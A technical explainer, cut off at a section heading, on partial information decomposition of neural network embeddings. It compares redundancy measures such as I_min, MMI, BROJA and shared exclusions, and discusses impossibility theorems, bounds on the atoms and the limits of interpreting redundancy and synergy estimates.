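# Partial information decomposition of neural network embeddings: what the atoms mean and when the estimates are meaningless

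## What partial information decomposition measures

Partial information decomposition (PID) is an information-theoretic method for dividing up the information that two or more variables carry about another variable. It separates the information available from any one of them, the information available from only one of them, and the information available only when they are observed together. Williams and Beer (2010) introduced PID in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* as a general tool, with the responses of nerve cells to a stimulus as one example. Researchers have also applied it to artificial neural networks since at least 2017.

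### Embeddings, entropy and mutual information

Each layer of a neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding (many papers call it a representation). Each number is the activation of one unit, or neuron. The embedding is deterministic for a given input but varies between inputs, so drawing inputs at random from a dataset makes it a random variable.

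Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it. If T takes the value t with probability p(t), its entropy in bits is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log2 p(t)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely answers has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right.

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

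I(T;X) = H(T) − H(T|X)

Here H(T|X) is the average entropy of T that remains once X is known. Suppose half the pictures in a dataset show cats and half show dogs, and let T be the label, which has 1 bit of entropy. A unit X that is on for every cat and off for every dog leaves no uncertainty about T, so I(T;X) = 1 bit. A unit that is on equally often for cats and dogs gives 0 bits. A unit that is on for 89% of the cats and 11% of the dogs gives about half a bit.

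Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, so it detects nonlinear dependence that correlation can miss. But it doesn't measure the direction of the relationship or whether the network uses the information. A unit that is off for cats and on for dogs also carries 1 bit, as does a unit whose activation no later part of the network uses.

### Three equations for four unknowns

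In PID the variable that the information is about is the target, T, and the variables that carry it are the sources, X1 and X2. The joint mutual information I(T;X1,X2) gives the total that the two sources provide. Williams and Beer asked how each source contributes to that total, and they distinguished the possibilities that became the four atoms of the decomposition:

- redundancy, R: information about the target that either source provides alone
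- unique information, U1 and U2: information that one source provides and the other does not
- synergy, S: information available only from both sources together

The atoms have to add up to the quantities that Shannon's theory already supplies. A single source provides its own unique information and whatever it shares with the other, and the pair provides everything:

I(T;X1) = R + U1

I(T;X2) = R + U2

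I(T;X1,X2) = R + U1 + U2 + S

The left-hand sides can all be computed from the probabilities. The right-hand sides contain four unknowns, and three equations cannot fix them, a shortfall that Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, also point out. Solving for the other atoms in terms of R makes the freedom visible:

U1 = I(T;X1) − R

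U2 = I(T;X2) − R

S = I(T;X1,X2) − I(T;X1) − I(T;X2) + R

If the redundancy R increases by 0.1 bits, both unique atoms must fall by 0.1 bits and synergy must rise by 0.1 bits for all three equations to still hold. A definition that gives higher redundancy therefore gives synergy that is higher by the same amount.

The decomposition therefore needs a definition from outside Shannon's theory. This is usually a formula for R, called a redundancy measure, which determines the other terms. Williams and Beer proposed one, and other researchers soon disputed it. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus on which is best.

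### Three cases in bits

Three small systems show what the atoms should mean. In each of them the sources are fair coins with values 0 and 1.

| Target | I(T;X1) | I(T;X2) | I(T;X1,X2) | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bit that both sources copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The pair of two independent bits (intended reading) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or of two independent bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

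In the first example, the copied bit, two units are both on for cats and off for dogs, so either one gives the label and the second adds nothing. Subtracting I(T;X1) = 1 bit from the joint information of 1 bit leaves U2 + S = 0. If atoms cannot be negative, U2 and S are both zero, so R must be 1 bit.

Exclusive-or is the opposite extreme. The target T is 1 when the two sources differ and 0 when they agree. T is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever value X1 takes, so X1 alone provides no information about T, and neither does X2. The single-source equations become 0 = R + U1 and 0 = R + U2, which forces R, U1 and U2 to zero. Together the sources determine T, so all 1 bit of information is synergy. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compares synergy to an encrypted text and its key, each useless without the other.

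The remaining case is harder. Let the target be the pair (X1, X2), such as a four-valued label where one source gives the animal (cat or dog) and the other gives the setting (indoors or outdoors). The natural answer is that each source contributes 1 unique bit, but R = 1, U1 = U2 = 0 and S = 1 also satisfy the equations without any negative atoms. Williams and Beer's own measure gives this second answer. In *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012), Harder and colleagues objected that two sources can provide the same amount of information without providing the same information. The objection is intuitive, though not everyone accepts it. As Liardi and colleagues explain, one can rename the target's four values A, B, C and D without changing any probability, and it is then much less obvious that the sources share nothing. The rule that atoms are non-negative is enough to settle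 the copied bit and the exclusive-or, but this case needs the extra definition, as do most real data.

### Co-information and what it hides

One way round the difficulty is to report only what the three mutual informations settle by themselves. Co-information does this:

I(T;X1) + I(T;X2) − I(T;X1,X2)

Substituting the atoms gives (R + U1) + (R + U2) − (R + U1 + U2 + S) = R − S, because the unique atoms cancel. The result is +1 for the copied bit and −1 for exclusive-or. Long before 2010, neuroscientists used the same quantity with its sign reversed, called interaction information, to measure synergy.

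A difference between two amounts can be zero even when both are large. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives a simple example of this cancellation. The target consists of three independent fair bits, Z1, Z2 and Z3, and a further coin N is independent of the target. The source X1 contains Z1, Z2 and the exclusive-or of Z3 with N, while the source X2 contains Z2 and N.

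Z1 appears only in X1, and Z2 appears in both sources. Z3 can be recovered only from both sources together, by using N to undo the exclusive-or. So R, U1 and S are 1 bit each and U2 is zero. The single-source mutual informations are 2 bits and 1 bit, and the joint is 3 bits, so co-information is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 even though the sources both overlap and interact. Williams and Beer describe a smaller system in which the same thing happens, with half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy by their measure.

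Co-information is also zero for the target made of two independent bits under either reading (0 − 0 or 1 − 1), so it cannot be used to decide between them.

With a third source, even the sign no longer distinguishes redundancy from synergy. The extended formula gives +1 both for a purely redundant system, in which three sources all copy the target bit, and for a purely synergistic one, in which the target is the parity of three independent source bits (exclusive-or extended to three sources). Williams and Beer used this pair to argue that a full decomposition was necessary. *Partial Information Decomposition*, a documentation page for the information-theory software package dit, shows the same values in a worked computation.

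### The lattice of atoms for more sources

With three sources, unlike with two, information can be redundant between one source and the synergy of the other two. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent bits, T is their exclusive-or, and X3 is a copy of T. The single bit of information about T is then available from X3 alone, and also from X1 and X2 jointly. Williams and Beer write the atom for such information as {3}{12}, where each pair of braces lists a group of sources that is sufficient to obtain it. In this notation, the four atoms for two sources are {1}{2} for redundancy, {1} and {2} for the unique parts, and {12} for synergy. No group in a label may contain another group in the same label, because if X1 suffices, then X1 with X2 also suffices, and listing the larger group would add nothing.

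The labels form a redundancy lattice, a partial ordering in which one label is below another when any information available in the lower way is also available in the higher way. For two sources, {1}{2} is at the bottom, {1} and {2} are above it, and {12} is at the top. A redundancy measure assigns a cumulative amount of information to every label. The atom at each label is its cumulative amount minus all the atoms below it, a calculation called Möbius inversion. For two sources, this reproduces the formulas above. R is the amount at {1}{2}, each unique atom is the amount at {1} or {2} minus R, and synergy is the amount at {12} minus the other three atoms.

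The number of atoms follows the Dedekind numbers, which grow faster than exponentially with the number of sources. For n sources, there are only 2^n − 1 mutual informations to constrain the atoms, one for each non-empty group of sources.

| Sources | Atoms | Mutual informations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | over 7.8 million | 63 |

One definition supplies the single missing number for two sources, but 11 numbers are missing for three sources and 151 for four. A decomposition that behaves well with two sources also may not do so with more. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, showed that one well-motivated two-source decomposition cannot be extended to the full lattice while keeping every atom non-negative.

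A layer with thousands of neurons is far too large to decompose fully, so Ehrlich and colleagues treat every neuron as a source only in small layers. Most other studies of embeddings use two sources at a time, but a source can be a whole vector without any change to the equations. Some studies compute the atoms for every pair of components and average them, which can miss information that only larger groups provide. In the three-bit parity example, any two sources together provide no information about the target, so every pairwise atom would be zero even though all the sources together provide one bit of synergistic information.

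### What researchers hope to learn from the atoms

Partial information decomposition is appealing largely because accuracy doesn't show which inputs a model used. A model that answers questions about pictures may use the picture, guess from the wording of the question, or combine the two, and it can be correct in each case. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) compare 26 models, taking the image and text embeddings as sources and the model's own answer as the target. They interpret the image's unique information as reliance on visual cues, the text's as reliance on what the model has already learned from language, and synergy as fusion of image and text.

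Researchers hope to use PID to find where information comes together inside language models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of PID for time series to pairs of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The paper reports that synergy dominates in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones, and compares this pattern with the human brain. Halder and colleagues study the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. They embed each step and treat redundancy with earlier steps as a sign of repetition. Ehrlich and colleagues ask how many neurons an observer must read at once, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the class label.

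Riedl and Rosas propose synergy as a test for emergence, the claim that a system is more than the sum of its parts. Under their test, behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Synergy is therefore required for emergence but does not prove it.

### Three questions for every reported atom

All of these uses move from a number to a statement about a network. The move can fail at three points, and a question belongs to each:

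1. Is the quantity defined and finite?
2. Does the estimate exceed what data without the property would give?
3. Does the value support the claim that its authors make from it?

Infinite mutual information has already undermined one prominent line of research. An ordinary network is deterministic, and distinct inputs almost always produce distinct activations, so an exact embedding identifies its input. If the input is continuous, the mutual information between the two is infinite. If the target is a class label that the input determines, the mutual information between the embedding and the label equals the label's full entropy at every layer. For ten equally likely classes, that is 3.32 bits, even in an untrained network, provided that different inputs still give different activations. As Ehrlich and colleagues recount, influential studies of the 2010s sorted activations into bins and reported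 how the information changed during training. Critics later showed that those figures did not estimate the network's true mutual information.

The atoms have the same problem. When each of two embeddings identifies the input, each alone provides all 3.32 bits, and so does the pair. As with the copied bit, all the information is then redundant, no matter what the network has learned. The quantities can become meaningful again if noise is added or if the network itself restricts activations to a few values.

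Zero is often the wrong baseline for an estimate of synergy. Finite samples alone can push the estimate above zero, and synergy may be common anyway. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) argues that it is the norm in large systems. The paper uses O-information, which is negative when synergy outweighs redundancy, and finds it negative in about 63% of the volume of admissible systems. This figure doesn't measure how often trained networks have negative O-information, but it weakens any argument that treats the presence of synergy as remarkable in itself. Shuffled data and untrained networks are fairer baselines. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues examined checkpoints of one model, Pythia-1B, from successive points in training and found that the concentration of synergy in the middle layers was absent at the start and formed gradually. This suggests that the architecture alone does not produce the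 pattern.

Even a finite value well above its baseline may not support a paper's interpretation of it. Atoms depend only on the joint probabilities of the variables, and different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. For example, X1 and X2 could be independent fair coin tosses, with T computed as their exclusive-or. The joint probabilities are the same if T and X1 are the coin tosses and X2 is computed as their exclusive-or. Both systems have 1 bit of synergy about T, but T is computed from X1 and X2 only in the first.

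Claiming that a network integrates two sources requires further evidence, most directly from intervening on the network. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added noise to the quarter of attention heads that ranked as most synergistic, which reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads or to the most redundant ones. This is good evidence that those heads matter, but it doesn't show whether they matter because of their synergy or because of something else that heads in the middle layers have in common.

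## How the choice of redundancy measure changes the atoms

The three mutual informations of a two-source system are one number short of determining its four atoms, and a redundancy measure supplies that number. Each measure needs a rule for when two sources provide the same information. Four measures appear in work on neural networks: Williams and Beer's I_min, minimum mutual information (MMI), BROJA and shared exclusions. Because their rules differ, they can give different atoms even for tiny systems with known probabilities.

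Two small systems show the differences. In the AND gate, the sources X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and T is 1 only when both are 1, so T has an entropy of 0.811 bits. If X1 is 0, T must be 0, and if X1 is 1, T is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing X1 therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about T, so X1 provides 0.311 bits. X2 provides the same amount, and the pair provides all 0.811 bits.

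In the three-class system, a picture shows a cat, a dog or a bird with equal probability. Unit X1 is on only for cats and unit X2 only for dogs. Each unit provides 0.918 bits about the class, and the pair provides all 1.585 bits.

### I_min and MMI: the same amount

I_min starts from specific information, the average amount that a source provides when the target has one particular value t:

I(X; T=t) = Σ p(x|t) log2 [p(t|x) / p(t)]

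Averaging this over the target's values gives the ordinary mutual information. I_min instead takes the smaller of the two sources' amounts at each value and averages those:

R = Σ p(t) min{I(X1; T=t), I(X2; T=t)}

When the picture shows a cat, X1 is on and raises the probability of "cat" from 1/3 to 1, which is 1.585 bits. X2 is off, which rules out dogs and raises the probability only to 1/2, or 0.585 bits. Dogs give the same result with the units swapped. For birds, both units are off and each provides 0.585 bits. The minimum is 0.585 bits in all three cases, so I_min gives R = 0.585 bits, with 0.333 bits for each of the other three atoms.

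MMI drops the comparison value by value and takes the smaller total:

R = min{I(T;X1), I(T;X2)}

For the three-class system, this gives R = 0.918, no unique information and S = 0.667. For the AND gate, I_min and MMI agree because the sources are interchangeable. Both give R = 0.311, U1 = U2 = 0 and S = 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5.

Both measures treat equal amounts of information as the same information, which is the weakness Harder and colleagues objected to. I_min compares the amounts for each target value, and MMI compares only the averages. For example, X1 and X2 each provide 0.585 bits about a bird, but X1 rules out cats and X2 rules out dogs. I_min still counts these 0.585 bits as shared.

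MMI also has a consequence that matters for reading published results. Suppose X1 is the source with less information. Then R = I(T;X1), and the equations for the other atoms become

U1 = 0

U2 = I(T;X2) − I(T;X1)

S = I(T;X1,X2) − I(T;X2)

Under MMI, the weaker source never has unique information, whatever the data, so a finding that only one of two sources contributes uniquely follows from the formula. Synergy is the information the weaker source adds to the stronger one. In the three-class system, the dog detector separates dogs from birds, which the cat detector cannot do. Most people would call that unique information, but MMI counts it as synergy. Several studies of attention heads use MMI because it requires only the three mutual informations.

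### BROJA: equally useful for any decision

BROJA takes its name from the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, who proposed it in 2014. They assumed that redundant and unique information depend only on how each source relates to the target by itself. How the two sources occur together should affect only the synergy. The definition therefore considers every joint distribution q that keeps both source-target relationships of the true distribution p:

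Δ = {q : q(t,x1) = p(t,x1) and q(t,x2) = p(t,x2)}

The atoms come from minimising over this set:

U1 = min over q in Δ of I_q(T;X1|X2)

U2 = min over q in Δ of I_q(T;X2|X1)

S = I(T;X1,X2) − min over q in Δ of I_q(T;X1,X2)

R = I(T;X1) − U1

Here I_q(T;X1|X2) is conditional mutual information, the information about T that X1 adds when X2 is already known. The same q solves all three minimisations because I(T;X1) and I(T;X2) are the same for every q in the set.

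X1 has no unique information when someone who observes only X2 could add random noise to it, or otherwise scramble it, to produce a variable that is related to the target T exactly as X1 is. That person would then do at least as well as someone who observes X1 in any decision whose payoff depends on T. Redundancy therefore concerns how useful the sources are for such decisions. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) consider this reading plausible in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*.

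In the AND gate, both sources are 1 when T = 1. T = 0 has probability 3/4, which for each source splits into 1/2 for the value 0 and 1/4 for the value 1. Here q can have any pairing of these values, including one where the sources are always equal. Neither source then adds information about T to the other, so both unique atoms are zero. The joint information under this q is 0.311 bits, which gives R = 0.311 and S = 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5. MMI gives the same atoms.

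In the three-class system, the class determines whether each unit is on, so Δ contains only the true distribution and synergy is zero. When X2 is off, which happens in two thirds of cases, X1 provides 1 bit by separating cats from birds. Each unit therefore has 0.667 bits of unique information, and only 0.252 bits are redundant.

BROJA synergy is zero whenever the target determines both sources. This happens when the sources are activations in a deterministic network and the target is the network's input, because the activations are functions of the input. A study that used BROJA with this target would find no synergy, whatever the network computed.

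### Shared exclusions: what both observers know

The shared-exclusions measure works with one outcome at a time. Suppose one observer sees X1 = x1 and another sees X2 = x2. Each of them can conclude that "X1 = x1 or X2 = x2" is true, even without knowing what the other saw. Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, define the redundancy of an outcome by how much this statement changes the probability of the actual target value:

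i(t; x1, x2) = log2 [p(t | X1 = x1 or X2 = x2) / p(t)]

R is the average of i over all outcomes. A shared exclusion is a possibility that both observations rule out. For a picture of a cat, X1 rules out dogs and birds and X2 rules out dogs, so the shared exclusion is dogs. For a bird, X1 rules out cats and X2 rules out dogs, so they share no exclusion and the redundancy is zero, whereas under I_min it is not.

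The AND gate has four equally likely outcomes:

| X1, X2 | T | Outcomes still possible | Probability of the actual T | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 00, 01, 10 | 3/4 to 1 | 0.415 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 00, 01, 11 | 3/4 to 2/3 | −0.170 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 00, 10, 11 | 3/4 to 2/3 | −0.170 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 01, 10, 11 | 1/4 to 1/3 | 0.415 |

The average is R = 0.123, which makes each unique atom 0.311 − 0.123 = 0.189 and synergy 0.311. In the middle two rows, the shared knowledge makes the true answer less likely. Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues call such events misinformative.

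In some systems the misinformation outweighs the information. One example is exclusive-or when both sources and the target equal 0. The shared knowledge "X1 = 0 or X2 = 0" leaves three possible outcomes, and T is 0 in only one of them, so the probability of the true value falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The same drop occurs for every other outcome, so R is −0.585 bits. Each source alone carries no information about T, so each unique atom must be +0.585 bits to cancel the redundancy.

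Continuous activations cause a further problem. The probability of an "or" statement involves adding the two sources' probabilities, but continuous variables have only probability densities, which depend on the units. Multiplying X1 by 100 divides its density by 100, so X2 dominates the sum. As the scale factor grows, R approaches I(T;X2). The 2024 paper therefore recommends either choosing a relative scale for the sources, for example by standardising them, or replacing the densities with copula densities, which do not depend on units. Two studies that scale the same activations differently could report different atoms.

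### The measures side by side

Each cell gives R, U and S in bits. The two sources play the same role in all five systems, so U1 = U2 = U.

| Target | I_min | MMI | BROJA | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit that both sources copy | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Pair of two independent bits | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.415, 0.585, 0.415 |
| Exclusive-or | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.585, 0.585, 0.415 |
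| AND | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0.123, 0.189, 0.311 |
| Three classes | 0.585, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.918, 0, 0.667 | 0.252, 0.667, 0 | 0.390, 0.528, 0.138 |

The three-class system is closest to an ordinary classifier, and its atoms vary the most across measures. Even without estimation error, its two units would appear largely redundant with substantial synergy under MMI, but specialised with no synergy under BROJA.

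### Two Gaussian cases

Researchers often model activations as Gaussian variables, because mutual information then depends only on variances and correlations. For a single target variable,

I(T;X) = ½ log2 [variance of T / variance of T given X]

Suppose T = X1 + X2 + N, where the sources and the noise N are independent and each has variance 1. T has variance 3. Given X1, its variance is 2, so X1 provides ½ log2(3/2) = 0.29 bits about T. Given both sources, its variance is 1, so the pair provides ½ log2(3) = 0.79 bits. MMI gives R = 0.29, U1 = U2 = 0 and S = 0.5.

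Now let T have variance 1 and let the sources be two noisy readings of it, X1 = T + N1 and X2 = T + N2, with independent noise of variance 1. Either reading alone halves the variance of T and provides 0.5 bits. Both together reduce it to a third, so the joint information is again 0.79 bits. MMI gives R = 0.5, U1 = U2 = 0 and S = 0.29.

These atoms are hard to match to their names. In the sum, MMI gives nonzero redundancy even though the sources are independent. It also gives 0.5 bits of synergy, although the effect of X1 on T does not depend on X2. This synergy arises because X2 acts as noise when only X1 is observed. With the noisy readings, the synergy comes only from averaging two measurements. Synergy between two units is therefore not evidence that a network combines them in a complicated way.

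BROJA would give the same numbers. If T and the sources are scaled to variance 1 and X1 has the stronger correlation with T, then shrinking X1 and adding independent Gaussian noise can lower that correlation until it equals the correlation between X2 and T (with a change of sign if necessary). The resulting variable is made from X1 alone but has the same joint distribution with T as X2 does. By BROJA's definition, X2 therefore has no unique information, so R = I(T;X2), which is the MMI value.

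The argument relies on one source being more informative about everything in the target. This can fail when the target is a vector. Let T consist of two independent Gaussian variables of variance 1, and let X1 be the first plus noise of variance 1 and X2 the second plus noise of variance 1. Each source provides 0.5 bits about T, and the pair provides 1 bit. MMI gives R = 0.5, U1 = U2 = 0 and S = 0.5, while BROJA gives each source 0.5 unique bits and sets the other atoms to zero. Agreement for scalar Gaussians therefore does not justify using MMI when the target is a whole embedding.

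Other Gaussian measures disagree with MMI even for scalars. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition*, replace the sources with copies that keep their individual relationships to T but are independent of each other given T. Redundancy is the mutual information between the copies. Applied to the two scalar cases, their formulas give:

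| System | MMI and BROJA: R, U, S | Conditionally independent copies: R, U, S |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two sources and noise | 0.29, 0, 0.5 | 0.08, 0.21, 0.29 |
| Two noisy readings | 0.5, 0, 0.29 | 0.21, 0.29, 0 |

The zero synergy for two noisy readings is appealing, but the same formulas can also make synergy negative. If the two readings have almost the same noise, they are near-duplicates, and the second adds almost nothing. The formulas still give only about 0.21 bits of redundancy, and synergy falls to about −0.29 bits. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) presents the same construction as the first explicit two-source formula to satisfy every axiom on its list, but those axioms don't require synergy to be non-negative.

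### Rauh and colleagues: three sources that do not fit

Several theorems show that no redundancy measure can have every property that researchers want. Liardi and colleagues have collected the known theorems in an automatic theorem prover, which checks whether a proposed list of properties is consistent.

The early result of Rauh and colleagues concerns three sources. Matthias and colleagues have since shown that it needs only these premises:

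1. No atom is negative.
2. If two sources are independent and the target is the pair of them, their redundancy is zero (the independent identity property).
3. Renaming the values of a source or the target, without merging any, leaves the atoms unchanged (re-encoding invariance).

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, let X3 be their exclusive-or, and let T be the triple (X1, X2, X3). Any two sources are independent and together determine the third. T is therefore a renaming of any pair, so by premises 2 and 3, every pair has zero redundancy.

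Each source provides 1 bit about T, but all three together provide only 2 bits. So if no atom is negative, at least two of the sources must provide some of the same information about T, which contradicts the zero redundancy of every pair.

The original proof used a stronger form of the second premise and relied on the third without stating it. It also assumed, unnecessarily, that adding a source cannot increase redundancy. Matthias and colleagues prove the contradiction for any number of sources from three up. It does not arise with two sources, because BROJA satisfies all three premises there.

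### The chain rule: a conflict with only two sources

The main theorem of the 2025 paper does apply to two sources. It keeps non-negativity and re-encoding invariance but replaces the identity property with a rule about targets that have parts:

R about (T1, T2) = R about T1 + R about T2 given T1

The last term is the redundancy that remains once T1 is known, averaged over the values of T1. Ordinary mutual information obeys this chain rule. For redundancy, the rule would let a researcher decompose a label in steps, for example "animal or vehicle" and then "which animal or vehicle".

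For the proof, let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, let E be their exclusive-or, and let the target consist of X1 and E. The chain rule applies to X1 and E in either order.

- **X1, then E.** X2 provides nothing about X1, so the sources share nothing about it. For an observer who already knows X1, the source X1 is a constant and shares nothing about E. The total is 0 bits.
- **E, then X1.** Neither source alone provides anything about E, so this step gives 0 bits. For an observer who knows E, however, each source determines X1. Both provide the full bit, so this step gives 1 bit of redundancy.

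The two targets differ only in the order of their parts, so re-encoding invariance requires the same answer for both, but the answers are 0 and 1.

The contradiction also follows from weaker premises. Re-encoding invariance is needed only for swapping the parts of the target. Non-negativity can be replaced with two weaker conditions: a source that provides no information about the target shares none about it, and two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it. Any two of the original three properties are compatible, but no measure can satisfy all three.

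| Measure | Non-negative atoms | Chain rule | Unchanged by re-encoding | Independent identity | Defined for three or more sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| MMI | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| BROJA | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Shared exclusions (discrete) | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

The row for MMI follows from its formula, and Matthias and colleagues give the others.

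Without the chain rule, redundancy can disappear when a coarse label is replaced with a finer one, even if the network stays the same. For example, BROJA gives 0.311 bits of redundancy about the AND of two independent bits but none about the pair itself, which determines the AND. I_min can behave this way too, as Liardi and colleagues note. Comparing atoms between studies with different label sets is therefore risky, even if both use the same measure.

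The theorem's counterexample uses discrete variables, and the paper leaves open whether a measure defined only for continuous variables could avoid the conflict. A measure might also satisfy all three properties on some restricted family of distributions.

### Identical atoms, 3 bits or 2

A more radical argument blames the lattice instead of the measures. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, avoid choosing a redundancy measure by building systems in which the size of each atom seems obvious. Their premises are:

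1. The target is a list of hidden variables, and it includes every hidden variable that it determines.
2. Any group of sources either determines a given target variable completely or provides nothing about it.
3. Each target variable belongs to the atom whose label lists the smallest groups that determine it, and the size of an atom is the entropy of the variables in it.

They then construct two systems with three sources. In both, the target consists of three fair bits, A, B and C, which are contained in sources 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Each source also holds extra bits, chosen so that any two sources together determine the target bit in the third. For example, source 2 holds a random bit and source 3 holds the exclusive-or of that bit with A. Neither of these bits reveals A alone, but together they determine it.

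By premise 3, the atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} are 1 bit each in both systems, and all others are zero. In one system the hidden bits A, B and C are independent, so the joint information is 3 bits. In the other, C is the exclusive-or of A and B, so the joint information is 2 bits. No single source reveals this link, so the labels do not change.

If the atoms are the same but the totals differ, no formula can recover the total from the atoms. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the labels leave out the relations between atoms, which are essential. The result applies only to decompositions with three or more sources.

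How much this proves depends on premise 3. In a standard decomposition the atoms must add up to the joint information, so no valid redundancy measure can give the second system three atoms of 1 bit and nothing else. A defender of the lattice can object that premise 3 counts C as a separate bit even though A and B already determine it. So the theorem is strongest against the intuitive reading of the labels. It shows that with three sources, the atoms cannot always match their labels bit by bit and also add up to the joint information.

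### Replies to the impossibility results

One response is to allow negative atoms, as the shared-exclusions measure does. Its supporters interpret a negative value as misinformation, as in the exclusive-or example, and can split each atom into an informative and a misinformative part, neither of which is negative. Matthias and colleagues find this coherent but put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a measure with negative atoms.

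Under shared exclusions, two neurons that provide no information about the label on their own can each have 0.585 bits of unique information about it. A positive unique atom therefore doesn't show that a neuron by itself provides information about the label.

Another reply is to drop one of the other premises. Re-encoding invariance is the hardest to give up, because an observer's uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should not depend on whether the forecast uses Celsius or Fahrenheit. The identity property is easier to reject, because it concerns a special case and doesn't extend any basic rule of information theory. Giving up the chain rule may be acceptable if the measure has a strong practical interpretation, as BROJA does.

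Some researchers give up the rule that atoms add up to the mutual information. In *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) propose a different summation rule for three variables when the target is all three together. In the system of Rauh and colleagues, three atoms of 1 bit each describe linked information, and the new rule leaves out one of them to reach the correct total of 2 bits. Matthias and colleagues object that information in X1 about the target is either also available from X2 or not, so redundant and unique information must add up to I(T;X1) if their names are to mean anything.

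A more pragmatic reply is that the atoms can be useful even if their names aren't taken literally. Matthias and colleagues cite infomorphic networks, in which each neuron learns by optimising an objective made from PID atoms, such as one that rewards redundancy. These networks learn supervised, unsupervised and memory tasks, which is good evidence that the atoms can serve as a training signal.

For a study that interprets a network, the pragmatic approach works best when claims about an atom follow the formula that defines it. Under MMI, "synergy of 0.5 bits" means that the weaker source adds 0.5 bits to what the stronger one provides. Under BROJA, it means that the joint information is 0.5 bits above the minimum possible given each source's joint distribution with the target. Both statements hold whichever axioms one prefers, but neither implies that the network fuses the two sources.

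## What can be said without choosing a redundancy measure

For two sources, I_min, MMI, BROJA and shared exclusions give different values for the atoms, but those values must be consistent with the same three mutual informations. If no atom is negative, these mutual informations limit how much the values can differ between any two measures. With more sources, mutual informations alone also determine certain averages over the whole lattice.

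### Bounds for two sources

Let C be the co-information, so that C = R − S under any measure. The unique atoms cannot be negative, so R cannot exceed I(T;X1) or I(T;X2). Synergy, which equals R − C, cannot be negative either, so R must be at least C:

max(0, C) ≤ R ≤ min{I(T;X1), I(T;X2)}

Subtracting C throughout gives the range for synergy. The upper limit simplifies because I(T;X1) − C = I(T;X1,X2) − I(T;X2), which is the conditional information I(T;X1|X2):

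max(0, −C) ≤ S ≤ min{I(T;X1|X2), I(T;X2|X1)}

Subtracting R from I(T;X1) gives the range for unique information:

max(0, I(T;X1) − I(T;X2)) ≤ U1 ≤ min{I(T;X1), I(T;X1|X2)}

The range for U2 is the same with the sources swapped.

In the AND gate, each source provides 0.311 bits and the pair provides 0.811, so C = −0.189. Redundancy can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, but synergy must be between 0.189 and 0.5. The same calculation for the other small systems gives these ranges in bits:

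| Target | C | R | U1 and U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit that both sources copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair of two independent bits | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Exclusive-or | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | −0.189 | 0 to 0.311 | 0 to 0.311 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| Three classes | 0.252 | 0.252 to 0.918 | 0 to 0.667 | 0 to 0.667 |

All the ranges for a system have the same width, which is the smallest of four values: the information each source provides alone and the information each adds when the other is known. The bounds are therefore most useful when one of these values is very small.

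MMI always gives the largest value in the range for R. Riedl and Rosas note that it can serve as an upper bound on redundancy even where it is not an appropriate measure. It also gives an upper bound on synergy, so a published MMI synergy is the most that any non-negative measure could give. Subtracting the MMI redundancy from the MMI synergy gives −C, which is the guaranteed minimum synergy when it is positive. For the AND gate, this is 0.5 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits. For the three-class system the difference is negative, so MMI's 0.667 bits of synergy could come entirely from the choice of measure, and BROJA gives zero synergy for the same system.

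### When the range excludes zero

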